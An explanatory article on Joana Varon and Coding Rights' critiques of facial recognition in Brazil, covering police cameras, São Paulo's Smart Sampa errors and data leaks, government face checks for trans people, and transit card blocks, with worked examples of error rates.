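# Joana Varon's positions on facial recognition and algorithmic surveillance in Brazil

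## Police cameras and Varon's 2019 testimony to Congress

In April 2019 Joana Varon presented her objections to police use of facial recognition at the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress. She is the executive director of Coding Rights, a Brazilian feminist organisation that studies technology and power. Most Brazilian facial recognition projects were then very new. The Instituto Igarapé, a think tank, counted 37 initiatives in 2019, and 19 of them dated from 2018 or 2019, according to Informe Manaus' *Tecnologias de reconhecimento facial são usadas em 37 cidades no país*. Varon also co-wrote a Coding Rights study of trans people and government face checks, and she and her colleague Vanessa Koetz helped collect the data for a regional survey by Venturini and Garay, *Reconhecimento facial na América Latina*. In 2022 Coding Rights helped launch a campaign for a ban on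 facial recognition in public spaces.

### How the software compares faces

A facial recognition system finds a face in an image and turns it into a list of numbers. Engineers train the software to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. The system then calculates a similarity score for a pair of faces and reports a match if the score is above the similarity threshold, a value that somebody has to choose.

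Fernandes, Branco and colleagues (2024), in a technical note for the Recife research institute IP.Rec, define facial recognition by two tasks, verification and identification. In verification, or one-to-one matching, the software compares a face with a single stored photo to check that a person is who they claim to be, as a government app does. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the software compares a face with a list of people to find out who it is. Police street cameras do identification, usually against a list of people with open arrest warrants.

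Both tasks can produce two kinds of error. In a false positive, the system mistakes one person for another, which on the street can lead to a wrongful arrest. In a false negative, it fails to recognise the right person, so a fugitive may go undetected or a citizen may be denied access to a public service. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so no setting eliminates both.

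Identification has a further difficulty because the system compares every passing face with every entry on the list. If each comparison has a small chance *p* of a false match, a list of *N* people gives each passer-by a chance of roughly *N* × *p* of being falsely matched. With 10,000 names and a one-in-ten-million chance per comparison, the system would falsely match about one passer-by in a thousand.

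### The hearing of 3 April 2019

The Chamber's science and technology committee called the hearing at the request of the deputy Bibo Nunes and four colleagues. The official record, Câmara dos Deputados' *Resultado de Reunião Ordinária* (2019), lists ten speakers, one of them absent. Varon was among the nine who attended. Three of the others worked for the federal government, including an officer of the intelligence agency Abin, and three worked for the technology companies FullFace, Huawei and NEC.

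Varon (2019) argued in *A questão das tecnologias de reconhecimento facial para aplicação em segurança pública* that the facial recognition systems then in use were ineffective and prone to error, with errors biased by class, gender and race, and that there was no correlation between falling crime and the presence of the technology. She also argued that the systems make abuse by the authorities easier and help sustain a discriminatory system of prosecution. She found too little transparency and accountability about which technology the police use, what error tests they have run, what protects the data and what victims of abuse can do. The constitutional rights she named as at stake were freedom of movement, peaceful assembly, privacy, equality and the presumption of innocence.

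Her examples support these charges unevenly. As evidence of error, she cited 2018 press reports on failures in British police trials and the FBI's admission that its face database might not be reliable enough to find other photos of the same person, which would increase false positives. In São Paulo, her example was a police system that had cost the state about R$30 million. After a series of failures, the state was going to abandon the version it had bought in 2014 for R$9.8 million, and auditors had found that it ran only on Microsoft systems while the Civil Police used Linux. This is good evidence of bad procurement, but the passages she quoted don't discuss face matching.

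Rio de Janeiro's carnival cameras better illustrated her complaint about accountability. Varon reproduced a statement from the state's Military Police about the cameras planned for Copacabana. In it, the Military Police named the command centre that would store the data and the police forces that would follow the work. They also said they "will develop" protocols for officers on the street, so they had announced the cameras before finishing the rules.

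She closed with four demands: measures to prevent abuse, transparency, independent supervision and remedies. The preventive measures included the precautionary principle, which she quoted as a guarantee against potential risks that current knowledge cannot yet identify. She wanted transparency about the software, the make-up of the databases, who shares them, how long the data stay there, what the system costs and whether it works. Her position in the slides was that police use did not meet the conditions it needed to meet, but she did not call for a moratorium or a ban there. The slides are only an outline, so she may have gone further aloud.

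That put her closer to some of the other speakers than her later campaigning would suggest. Fabro Steibel, director of the Rio technology institute ITS Rio, also warned about error. Steibel (2019), in *4 pontos sobre Reconhecimento Facial*, cited algorithms that generate "92% false positives". But he separated good uses from bad ones, and asked whether the setting was controlled or open and who controlled the facial ID. On that view, a gate where people face the camera one at a time differs from a crowded street. Varon put more weight on the institution using the camera, and a more controlled setting does little to restrain a police force that abuses its tools. Two years later, ITS Rio also opposed one deployment, joining a call in *Nota técnica PL 865/2019* (2021) to veto a bill for facial recognition on São Paulo's metro.

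Daniel Domingues of NEC made the vendors' case in his slides. Domingues (2019) presented a system that helped customs officers at 15 international airports identify people on watchlists, and recommended face recognition because the person scanned doesn't have to do anything. Varon called the same property "invasive". Domingues agreed that false positives had to be reduced. His list of points for attention also included a single centralised database, the combined use of several kinds of biometrics, and mass enrolment. Measures like these may well make matching more accurate, but they do so by collecting more data about more people, which a privacy advocate would object to.

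### Why a small error rate can produce mostly wrong alerts

Steibel's 92% makes more sense as the share of alerts that were wrong than as the share of all faces the software misjudged. A hypothetical example shows how a system that is right almost all the time can produce such a number.

Suppose that cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, and that 100 of them belong to wanted people. The system detects 90% of the wanted, which gives 90 right alerts. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That is 0.1% of 999,900 people, or about 1,000 wrong alerts. Of the roughly 1,090 alerts, about 92% are wrong, and an officer who receives one has about a one-in-twelve chance of facing a wanted person. In general, if *w* is the share of wanted people in the crowd, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are right is

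*dw* / (*dw* + *f*(1 − *w*)).

When *w* is tiny, most alerts are correct only if *f* is even smaller. If a stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 80%, the same crowd would produce 80 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, and the system would miss ten more fugitives.

The 0.1% is an assumption, and current systems can do far better. Police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces in a trial and got nine wrong alerts, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026). CaraComp sells face recognition software, so its account deserves some caution. At that rate, though, the example would produce six or seven wrong alerts instead of 1,000, alongside the 90 right ones. Whether a police system mostly flags innocent people therefore depends on its software, threshold, cameras and list. Outsiders can judge this only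 if the police publish their errors, so Varon's demand for transparency is better supported here than any general statement about accuracy.

### Arrests and wrongful stops since 2019

Facial recognition spread quickly after the hearing. Later in 2019 the Ministry of Justice issued an order, Portaria 793, that consolidated its use in policing, according to *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025). The Center for Studies on Security and Citizenship (CESeC), a Rio research centre that tracks police use of facial recognition, produced this national survey with the federal Public Defender's Office (DPU). The survey counted 337 active projects, with 81 million Brazilians potentially under surveillance. By September 2025 CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, put the totals at 442 projects and 87 million people.

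These counts have limitations, but the growth is too large for them to explain. CESeC's monitoring project, Projeto Panóptico, builds its database from news sites, official gazettes, transparency portals, social media and freedom of information requests, and its "active" category includes projects still out to tender. The figures in the millions count people a system might scan, not just those it has scanned. The Igarapé figure of 37 also covered transport and border control, so the two series are not exactly comparable.

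CESeC's best-known finding is that about 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in its 2019 monitoring were Black. The figure is widely given as 90.5%, usually beside a count of 151 arrests. No whole number of people out of 151 comes to 90.5%, so the percentage must cover only the people whose race was on record. The arrest count also varies. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* gives CESeC's total for 2019 as 184 arrests, more than 90% of them of Black people, and its total for 2019 to 2022 as 509. Pablo Nunes added that the true number was much higher than his team could monitor.

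The national population is a poor baseline for the 90% figure, because the early arrests did not come from the whole country. Bahia has used the technology more than any other state, and about eight in ten of its residents are Black or mixed-race, the two census groups that Brazilian researchers usually count together as Black. The people whom police already stop are a closer comparison. In Rio, 63% of them are Black, according to Brasil de Fato (2022), a left-wing news outlet, though this figure covers only one city and the arrests came from several states. The best baseline would be the people on the watchlist. If 90% of them were Black, flawless software would produce the same figure. The finding is therefore weak evidence on whether the software misreads Black faces more often, which is a question for laboratory tests. It is more relevant to Varon's warning that the cameras would continue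 an existing pattern of prosecution.

People soon began citing the figure publicly without the qualification about missing records. In 2023 a São Paulo city councillor sued to stop the tender for the city's new camera system. In the suit, as quoted by J1 Diário, the councillor stated without qualification that 90.5% of people arrested through the technology in places that had tested it were Black.

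Wrongful stops are harder to count than arrests, because police forces publicize their successes. Brasil de Fato followed the case of Natan, a man stopped by officers of Rio's 22nd battalion in April 2024 after a false match. He was too frightened to accept a lift, but later went to a police station with advisers and cleared the matter up. The officers never turned up to give statements. Earlier that year, the battalion had posted on social media about three other uses of the cameras, presenting each as a success, the last one days before it stopped Natan. Rio's police published nothing comparable about errors.

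According to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025), researchers in a 2025 survey by CESeC and the Public Defender's Office mapped 24 cases of error between 2019 and April 2025. They also claimed that more than half of the stops prompted by the technology were misidentifications. The two figures cannot refer to the same set of stops, because CESeC alone knew of 509 arrests up to 2022, and 24 is far less than half of that. The 24 cases are best read as a minimum, since they are the ones that reached the press or a lawyer. The claim about half of all stops should not be applied to the whole country until the numbers of misidentifications and stops behind it are available.

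### Smart Sampa

São Paulo has better data than anywhere else in Brazil, partly because its programme, Smart Sampa, is so large and partly because the city publishes some of its errors. Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported that a court allowed the tender for the planned 20,000 cameras to go ahead in May 2023 after a temporary suspension. The system began operating in July 2024 and now has 50,000 cameras.

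The city says the programme catches people wanted by the courts. After seven months the mayor, Ricardo Nunes, told visiting mayors that it "puts criminals in jail", and ABCD Jornal's *Ricardo Nunes e Orlando Morando apresentam Smart Sampa a prefeitos* reported 596 fugitives captured, 1,792 people arrested in the act and 31 missing people found. By October 2026 the totals had reached 3,629 fugitives and 6,850 arrests in the act, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*. Prefeitura de São Paulo's leaflet *Maior sistema de câmeras inteligentes da América Latina* (2025) also credits the programme with protecting more than 5,500 women, answering more than 500 emergency calls from victims of domestic violence and booking more than 300 aggressors.

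The relevant figure for facial recognition is the 3,629, because picking a fugitive out of a crowd depends on a facial match, while an attentive operator can spot a robbery in progress with an ordinary camera.

Other authorities make the same case. Brasil de Fato reported that Rui Costa, then governor of Bahia, called his state's early experience a success. *O cerco silencioso contra a criminalidade em SP* (Nogueira, 2026) credits 15,000 captures to a wider police network in São Paulo that combines data from highways, the metro and private cameras. Public defenders advised the city of São Paulo not to use Smart Sampa at the 2025 carnival, but the city refused. A motion in the state legislature (Alesp) condemned the defenders' advice, and the legislature's public security committee wrote that the city had been right (Alesp, 2025).

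Between November 2024 and November 2025, police wrongly took 211 people to a station on Smart Sampa alerts and later released them. The news outlet Núcleo obtained the figures from the programme, and Miguel (2026) relays them in the opinion column *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros*. In 67% of the cases (about 141 people), the courts had failed to clear an old warrant, and in 28% (about 59 people), the face match was wrong. The city had counted more than 1,600 captured fugitives by August 2025, so on a rough comparison, police took one person to a station because of a wrong face match for every 25 or 30 fugitives captured. That ratio is far lower than in the hypothetical example above, which had eleven wrong alerts for each right one.

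The 211 people are only those whom police took to a station, however. The first edition of Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência* lists people whom police stopped and released on the street in a separate category. The corrective measures it lists include a higher similarity threshold, which should lead to fewer wrongful stops but more missed fugitives.

In one of the stale-warrant cases, a camera correctly identified a man, and police arrested him at a public health clinic. The city celebrated the arrest on its YouTube channel. At a hearing the next day, a judge noticed that the warrant dated from 2018 and that the man was already serving his sentence under an open regime. The state's lawyers blamed the national warrant database and argued that the officers had only acted on the alert. The man had been applying for a job as a driver, and colleagues had watched the video. Varon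 had asked in 2019 what remedies would exist. In this case, a court awarded the man R$5,000, treating the public exposure as serious and playing down the loss of liberty.

It is unclear whether the city's openness meets Varon's other demands. The city has published two transparency reports. In a reply printed by Brasil de Fato, it described the "Prisômetro", an LED panel that displays a running count of arrests, as another "transparency action", but the panel does not show errors. Miguel also cites a University of São Paulo dissertation, which argues that nobody can judge whether the system is racially biased without matching the racial distribution of its results to the locations of the stops.

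Varon had also asked about data security, which later failed at Smart Sampa. On 20 October 2026, the news site UOL revealed that outsiders had been able to access 181 user logins and passwords, the details of more than 6,000 security agents and instructions for replicating the platform's interface (Crobelatti, 2026, *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa*). The mayor blamed human error, removed an employee from duty and ordered staff to log in by facial recognition, according to Crítica's *Nunes diz que vazamento no Smart Sampa foi por falha humana* (2026). The National Human Rights Council asked for the programme's suspension. By mid-November, the police had opened an inquiry into restricted data that had been exposed for about 11 months, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026). Bolina (2026),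 in *Vazamentos do Smart Sampa expõem riscos da vigilância em SP*, counted two separate leaks.

### Does it reduce crime?

Arrest totals cannot show whether facial recognition reduces crime. Police might have caught the same fugitive a month later without the cameras, and a man wanted for an old offence may not have been about to commit another. Varon told Congress in 2019 that there was no correlation between falling crime and the presence of the technology. Her slides cited no study for this claim, and there was very little to study at the time.

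CESeC has since looked at Salvador, the capital of Bahia, and Rio. A researcher from its Panóptico project says in Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades* that street robbery and violent attacks on people did not change significantly in Salvador between 2019 and 2022, and that crime rose during Rio's 2019 pilot in Copacabana and around the Maracanã stadium. Neither result isolates the effect of the cameras, because crime might have risen more without them and the Salvador period includes the pandemic.

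For São Paulo, Pablo Nunes reports a study with a stronger design, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crime where the cameras were installed with the change over the same period in a comparison group without them. This removes the effect of anything that changed crime equally in both groups. The study found no significant change in São Paulo's crime indicators from the facial recognition cameras, which Nunes says cost R$10 million a month. It is the only evidence here that tries to separate the programme's effect from everything else going on in the city, and it favours Varon's side. However, it assumes that crime in both groups would have moved in parallel without the cameras, and Nunes is a committed opponent of the technology. The finding also doesn't rule out a modest reduction in crime, which could be too small for the method to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

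## A study of trans people and government face checks

In January 2021 Coding Rights published *Reconhecimento facial no setor público e identidades trans* (Silva and Varon 2021), a study of how face verification might affect trans and non-binary people. Federal agencies run these one-to-one checks when somebody takes a selfie in a government app to request a service. Mariah Rafaela Silva, a researcher and LGBT activist in Rio, did the interviews, and Varon coordinated the project with a colleague, Mariana Tamari.

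The main danger with police cameras is a false positive, but with a government app it is a false negative, which can shut someone out of a pension or a tax record.

Silva and Varon circulated an online questionnaire in trans groups, interviewed five trans activists in July and August 2020, and sent ten freedom of information requests to public bodies. Four went to Serpro, the federal data-processing company that supplies most of the government's face verification. The others went to the Ministry of Economy, the social security agency INSS, its technology company Dataprev and the state-controlled Banco do Brasil.

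### How a transition can break a match

The study starts from the identity document, which ties together a name, a sex and a photo. If the three don't seem to fit, officials may refuse to accept the holder's identity, and without a valid document she can't get basic services. In 2018 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that trans people could change their registered name and sex without surgery. Their identity numbers stay the same, and Silva and Varon point out that hormone therapy doesn't change fingerprints or irises. But it can change a face, so someone who transitions after being photographed for a driving licence may no longer look enough like the photo for the software to match the two.

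A new photo should fix that match, so the risk ought to be highest between the physical changes and the next renewal. The registered sex can cause a separate problem. Serpro's Datavalid service compares faces and also text, including name, sex and date of birth. A woman who has corrected one government register but not another could fail the text check even if her face matches.

Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary researcher at MIT and one of the five interviewees, said that facial recognition systems sort faces into men and women and so draw a false link between facial features and gender. This fairly describes gender classifiers, but verification software compares two lists of numbers and doesn't have to assign anyone a gender. Serpro described no gender classification step in its replies.

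Finally, Silva and Varon borrow the idea of "suspicious visibilities" from Toby Beauchamp, who studies how surveillance in the United States singles out trans people. Silva adds that skin colour determines how threatening a trans person seems to others. In Silva's 2019 research for the Instituto Transformar, Black trans women from favelas described security guards following them around supermarkets, and 90% named agents of the state as the main perpetrators of violence against them. When a face check fails, people in their position may have to prove their identity to an official who already distrusts them.

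According to the study, trans people already report that human checkers reject their documents as false. Viviane Vergueiro, another interviewee, described repeated trouble with her registered name at work but none with facial recognition itself. A remote check that worked could spare some people an unpleasant conversation at a counter. The software should therefore be compared with the clerk it replaces, but the study has no figures for either.

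### The argument from criminology

Silva and Varon also trace facial recognition to nineteenth-century criminology. In 1876 the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso argued that born criminals could be recognized by physical features, such as the size of the skull, hands and ears, and he associated crime with looking "primitive". In 1893 he and Guglielmo Ferrero extended the theory to women and treated motherhood as the mark of a normal woman. Around 1879 the French policeman Alphonse Bertillon proposed identifying suspects from 11 body measurements. Woodrow Bledsoe, Helen Chan Wolf and Charles Bisson, working in California in the 1960s, drew on Bertillon's work when they used computers to compare distances between parts of the face. Takeo Kanade automated the measuring in 1970.

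Lombroso, however, wanted to read character from the body, while Bertillon wanted to tell one person from another, which is what a pension app does. The app draws on Lombroso's work indirectly at most, and an ugly origin doesn't make a method inaccurate. The link to Bertillon is easier to defend. Serpro told the news site Congresso em Foco that its software finds points on a face, calculates the distances between them and uses artificial intelligence to learn features that can distinguish even identical twins.

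The computer scientist Nina da Hora (2026) takes the argument further in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*. She argues that the harm comes from turning a face into numbers at all. A typical system crops the face out of its surroundings, warps it into a standard pose and reduces it to 512 numbers. It treats whatever doesn't fit the standard as noise, including changes from ageing, injury or medical treatment. A threshold then sets how much a face can change before an institution refuses to accept that someone is the same person. Equal error rates for every group would not resolve her objection, because the institution would still be imposing the standard.

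This describes the predicament of someone in transition rather well, although da Hora's critique is conceptual and includes no experiment on trans faces. But people need some way to prove who they are at a distance, and any document imposes a standard form. Da Hora proposes alternatives, including digital credentials that people hold themselves and identity vouched for by a community. Whether these are better depends largely on whether they would shut out fewer people, which would need to be tested.

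### The questionnaire

Twenty-two people answered the questionnaire: ten trans women, four travestis (a Brazilian feminine gender identity), four non-binary people, three trans men and one other person. Fifteen were Black or mixed-race, and eight lived on no more than half the minimum wage. Twenty-one answered most of the opinion questions.

| Opinion about facial recognition | Respondents out of 21 |
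|---|---|
| It could expose them to embarrassment | 20 |
| It could add to stigma | 20 |
| It could operate in a transphobic way | 19 |
| It could make officials stop them more often | 18 |
| It could keep them out of other countries | 17 |
| It could put their privacy at risk | 16 |
| Wide use for identification is undesirable | 14 |
| It would not make society safer | 11 |

The respondents were less certain about whether the technology could guarantee people's right to identify their own gender, a question central to the study. Ten said no, two said yes and nine said maybe. Silva and Varon suggest that many of the nine didn't know enough about how the systems work.

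Under the charts, Silva and Varon warn that the numbers are not statistically representative. Their English summary, *Threats in the usage of facial recognition technologies for authenticating transgender identities*, repeats the warning and describes the respondents as activists engaged in the rights agenda. *Rights group says there’s no transparency in face biometrics use*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, nevertheless attributed the answers to "large majorities of the Brazilian trans community".

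The questions were about what the technology could do, not what it had done to the respondents, so even a representative sample would have measured expectations. The answers are decent evidence that some trans activists distrust government face checks, but not of how often the checks fail. The study's one concrete case of face software locking out a trans person involves a student's bus pass.

### What the agencies answered

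Serpro gave no false positive statistics. It replied that compiling them would require monitoring all the data its clients send, which would breach confidentiality. The objection has some merit, because a log of live checks records scores, which alone don't show whether the software accepted an impostor. But a company can measure errors before release by using photos of people whose identity it already knows, and Silva and Varon made much the same point about pilot tests. Banco do Brasil, which was testing its own system on employees, said it was collecting data on both kinds of error and reviewing the images from log-ins.

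For driving licences, Serpro treats a match as having "very high probability" when two images are more than 93% similar, and it wrote that its algorithms had already reached 99.9% accuracy. The 93% is a threshold, not an error rate. The 99.9% is less useful because Serpro did not say which photos it used, at what threshold, or whether the figure covered false positives, false negatives or both.

Silva and Varon asked what happens to a person who transitions and falls below 93%. That person is not necessarily locked out. Datavalid rates a face as a low, high or very high probability match, and the bank or agency using the service decides how to act on the rating. A cautious bank might reject a "high" that a welfare office would accept. How often people are locked out therefore depends partly on Serpro's clients, and Serpro refused to name the private ones, citing commercial secrecy.

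INSS gave more detail. It was testing face checks as "proof of life", the routine confirmation that a pensioner is still alive, which people otherwise give at a bank. In a first trial, from July to September 2019, the system validated 64.32% of the checks, and more than 80% in some regions. A pilot with about 300,000 beneficiaries followed in 2020. Of the people who opened the service, 70.89% completed it, 4.53% failed and 24.57% never did the face check.

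Silva and Varon asked about the profile of "almost 30%" of users, a figure that combines two different problems by counting people who failed the check together with people who never tried it. Of all users, 70.89% passed and 4.53% failed, so the failure rate among those who attempted the check was about 6%. The people who never tried may have lacked a suitable phone, lost patience or changed their minds. Some may have expected the software to reject them, in which case the 6% understates the problem. But a few of the failures may have been correct refusals, since proof of life exists partly to catch relatives who collect a dead person's pension.

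Six failures in a hundred attempts would still be a lot for a national service, because 60,000 of every million pensioners who attempted the check would fail. During the pilot, they could still go to the bank in person, but the harm would be much greater if INSS ever ended that option. The study's English summary and the Congresso em Foco article both quote the 64.32% and leave out the later pilot, which makes the system look worse than it does in the study's newest data.

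No agency broke its figures down by race or gender. This is the most important gap for the study's thesis, but the requests were only for overall margins of error and false positive statistics. Biometric Update was therefore wrong to report that Serpro had refused to provide error rates for trans licence holders in particular. The study also quotes INSS's statement that it had identified no "ocorrências do gênero" while discussing demographic differences. The phrase means "occurrences of that kind", and in the annex INSS uses it to answer a question about false positives.

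### What the bias tests measured

Silva and Varon relied on foreign tests because they had no Brazilian breakdown to work from. The best known is Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The programs made more errors on women with darker skin. According to Silva and Varon, Black people's faces accounted for 93.6% of the errors Microsoft's software made in labeling gender.

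Gender Shades tested gender classification, in which software guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, but not identification or verification. One program may label a trans woman a man, which is itself a harm, while another correctly matches her to her licence photo. The 2021 study blurs this distinction by describing the results as errors in identifying faces. The English summary goes further, saying the software fails to "recognize" Black women, and also lists Amazon in place of Face++. Silva and Varon do acknowledge in the study that Gender Shades did not measure errors on trans and non-binary faces.

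*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), in its review of earlier research, gives a better reason to expect unequal results from verification. Similarity scores are distributed differently across demographic groups, so a single threshold can produce different error rates. A cut-off of 93% might be lenient for one group and strict for another, but only tests on the actual software can show whether it is.

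In 2019, the US standards institute NIST ran tests of this kind on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-one matching, American algorithms had high false positive rates for Asian and Black faces, and even higher rates for Indigenous faces. In one-to-many searches, Black women had the most false positives. Serpro cited NIST to Coding Rights as a model for its practices but did not supply a NIST result for its own algorithm.

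These results are more relevant than those of Gender Shades because they concern matching, but they are mostly about false positives, which in a government app let a stranger into someone's account. If Serpro's software had the same error pattern as the American algorithms, its Black and Indigenous users would be more exposed to impostors. That would be a serious failing and a good reason to demand Brazilian tests, but it would not show that the software locks Black or trans users out more often, which was the main concern raised in the study.

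Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), in *UFPR-PEs*, tested facial recognition on Brazilian faces, though not Serpro's system. They compared 547,519 face images from public videos of 5,103 elected politicians with official candidate portraits, using the race each politician had declared to the electoral authorities. They ran one widely used type of model and sorted the images by difficulty. The model picked the right politician from the portraits for 99.97% of the easy images, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.10% of the hard ones. On the easy and medium images, accuracy was very high for every racial group. On the hard ones, it was highest for white politicians, lower for Black and *parda* (roughly, mixed-race) politicians, whose results were similar, and lowest for Asian and Indigenous politicians.

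Accuracy collapsed on hard images partly because Diano and colleagues defined "hard" as a low similarity score between the video image and the portrait. The racial gaps within that set are more informative, but the order of the groups changed when the researchers allowed for people who might not be in the database, and Indigenous politicians then had the highest accuracy. The racial comparison also covers identification, not verification. A selfie taken face-on in good light probably resembles the easy images, so a good modern model may show little racial difference in a government app. The difference could be larger for pensioners with cheap phones and bad lighting, and nobody outside Serpro can tell how its model compares.

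Researchers at the University of Campinas (Unicamp) reached a more pessimistic result in 2026. They tested three AI architectures and found that all three failed on the same faces, according to da Hora's article *Estudo brasileiro examina falhas dos sistemas atuais de reconhecimento facial* (2026). If systems with different designs fail on the same faces, the cause is probably something they share, such as the training photos, and changing supplier might not help the people affected. The finding doesn't show how often government selfies fail.

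Gender Shades, the NIST tests and the politicians' benchmark did not measure how well software matches people to photos taken before they transitioned, so none of them answers the study's central question. A proper test would compare similarity scores for those photo pairs with scores for other people's photos taken the same number of years apart, because ageing lowers the scores too. It would also have to apply the thresholds that agencies actually use.

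Silva and Varon drew different lessons from the evidence of bias when they spoke to Congresso em Foco. Silva wanted larger and more diverse sets of training faces, and programmers who understood human rights. Varon wanted transparency and data protection, so that the public could see "what type of bodies" the systems were excluding, and she worried about databases that kept growing. The two aims conflict to some extent, because the groups the software serves worst would have to hand over more photos to improve it.

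### The licence database

Even flawless software would not address the other concern raised in the study. Serpro runs the national register of driving licences and sells companies face checks against the photos people gave to get those licences. Clients don't receive the photos. They submit an image of a face and get back a score or a probability band, and Serpro says all the processing happens in its own data centre. This is a meaningful safeguard against a careless bank, but not against a government body with permission to copy the register.

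In June 2020 The Intercept Brasil published leaked documents in which the intelligence agency Abin asked Serpro for data on every driving licence holder, including photos, addresses, phone numbers, parents' names and vehicle records. There were about 76 million licences at the time, equal to 36% of the population. When Coding Rights asked for an explanation, Serpro answered in July that the traffic department had revoked its authorisation, that nobody had signed a contract and that it had not provided the service. Serpro added that it does not assess why a client wants the data once the traffic department has agreed.

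The last part of the answer is the most worrying because it leaves the decision to a single department. The 2019 decree the department had relied on, which covers data sharing within the federal government, was still in force when Silva and Varon published. Serpro uses the photos for verification, but with a copy of the register, Abin could also have searched all 76 million for an unknown face. If each comparison had a one-in-ten-million chance of a false match, as assumed in the earlier street-camera example, each search would return about eight wrong people.

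Varon also asked whether the buyer would get access to the biometric data if the Bolsonaro government went ahead with its plan to sell Serpro. Serpro told Congresso em Foco that a sale would not affect Brazilians' data, because it only operates the databases and does not own them. That is a sound point about legal control, but an operator still has the data on its machines, and the OECD had warned that people could lose control of their personal data through the sale. The dispute became less urgent in April 2023, when President Lula's government removed Serpro from the list of companies to be privatised.

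## Facial recognition on buses, on the metro and in airports

Many Brazilian bus systems use face verification to check that the person travelling on a free or discounted card is its owner. When somebody taps the card at the turnstile, a camera above the card reader photographs the passenger, and software compares the image with the owner's registration photo. If the two aren't similar enough, the system flags possible fraud and the operator may block the card. These cameras became compulsory in the Federal District, which contains Brasília, in April 2018, according to *Face Recognition* (Santos, 2018), a University of Brasília thesis on surveillance in public transport.

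Operators want the checks because a borrowed student pass costs them a fare, or costs the public budget a subsidy meant for somebody else. It is reasonable to want to prevent this, but the people the checks wrongly reject often have the discount because they can't easily pay the full fare.

### Blocked cards

Silva and Varon report that facial recognition software did not recognise Maria Eduarda, a Black trans student in the Federal District, as the owner of her travel pass, and that the transport agency, DFTrans, blocked it. She appealed to the agency to lift the block, but remained without the pass and the travel benefit that was supposed to guarantee her access to education.

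Silva and Varon blame both the technology and the agency's handling of her appeal. The handling of the appeal looks worse, because an official with the two photos and an identity document could have corrected the mistake in minutes. The study cites a video about the case but gives no similarity score and no explanation from DFTrans. The mismatch could have come from a change in her appearance, poor performance on darker skin, a bad camera angle or something else.

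Pablo Nunes of CESeC told Brasil de Fato in 2022 that trans people were losing their travel cards because of these systems, and that Coding Rights had documented the problem very well. But the 2021 study describes only one such case, and Silva and Varon acknowledge that nobody has systematic data on the errors.

They also cite a much larger number from São Paulo, where the municipal transport company SPTrans announced it had blocked 331,641 cards in two years after introducing facial recognition. They ask who the cardholders were and whether all the blocks were justified.

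The total is not enough to work out how much fraud the cameras stopped or how many blocks were wrong. It may include cards lent every day, cards lent once, and cards used only by their owners. To estimate the fraud stopped, SPTrans would have to publish how many blocks it confirmed as misuse and how many fares it had lost on those cards. It would also need to allow for people who stopped lending their cards once they knew about the cameras. To estimate how many blocks were wrong, its staff would have to investigate a random sample. Successful appeals would give only a minimum, because some owners probably give up and pay.

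Wrong blocks can also be more common than a low error rate suggests, because the software checks the same person so often. If it wrongly rejects the owner on one trip in a thousand, and the errors are independent, an owner who makes 500 trips a year has about a 39% chance of being wrongly rejected at least once that year. An operator can avoid most of these blocks by waiting for several mismatches before it acts, or by having somebody look at the photos first.

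Waiting for repeated mismatches before blocking a card does little to protect a passenger whose face has changed since she registered. The software will probably reject her again the next day, so the rule will flag her along with people who habitually cheat. Her main safeguard is a person who looks at the photos and has the authority to unblock the card.

### Airports

In October 2020 Serpro and the Ministry of Infrastructure began testing a boarding system called Embarque Seguro ("safe boarding") at Florianópolis airport. It checks passengers' faces against government records, initially those of the traffic department, so that they can board without showing an identity document. According to Silva and Varon, Serpro promised in its announcement to add other government databases, and described a link to a passenger information system that lets the Federal Police and the health and agricultural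 inspection services assess the risk posed by travellers.

The customs system that NEC had presented to Congress in 2019 was past the pilot stage and installed at 15 international airports, so Silva and Varon asked the federal tax authority for its false positive statistics. The authority replied that none existed, but that the purchase had been conditional on the software passing acceptance tests, which included a limit on false positives.

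Those tests came from a 2014 tender and could not show how the system performed on real passengers in 2020. Serpro had at least cited its clients' confidentiality. Customs officers have the passenger and the passport in front of them, so they could count wrong matches. They would need to record why they stopped each passenger, because the authority also uses travellers' declared income and occupation to decide whom to inspect.

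Bruna Benevides, a Black trans woman who serves in the Brazilian Navy and worked for the national trans association ANTRA, told Silva that officers always stop her at airports. She once saw a security employee signal to a colleague to set off the scanner's alarm. She said the last officer in the customs lane for people with nothing to declare always directs her aside. The federal Public Defender's Office was following her complaint, and she knew of others in Amazonas, São Paulo, Pará and Ceará.

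Her account mainly concerns human screening. Officers picked her out by sight, the machine in the alarm incident was a security scanner, and she did not claim that face recognition software had flagged her. Silva and Varon connect her account to the customs software because both involve deciding in advance which travellers look risky. The connection is plausible, since an officer who already distrusts trans passengers may be slow to believe that the software has made a mistake. Fernanda Monteiro, a digital security researcher, told Silva about another human check, around 2015, when staff came to her seat on a plane to confirm that she was the person on her documents.

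### Consent and the law

Before the 2021 study, Varon and the researcher Paz Peña wrote *Consent to our Data Bodies* (2019), which starts from feminist writing on sexual consent. In law, consent is usually modelled on a free and rational individual who says yes or no. Feminist critics object that a yes means little if the person had no power to refuse, a condition the writer Sara Ahmed describes as being "deprived of no".

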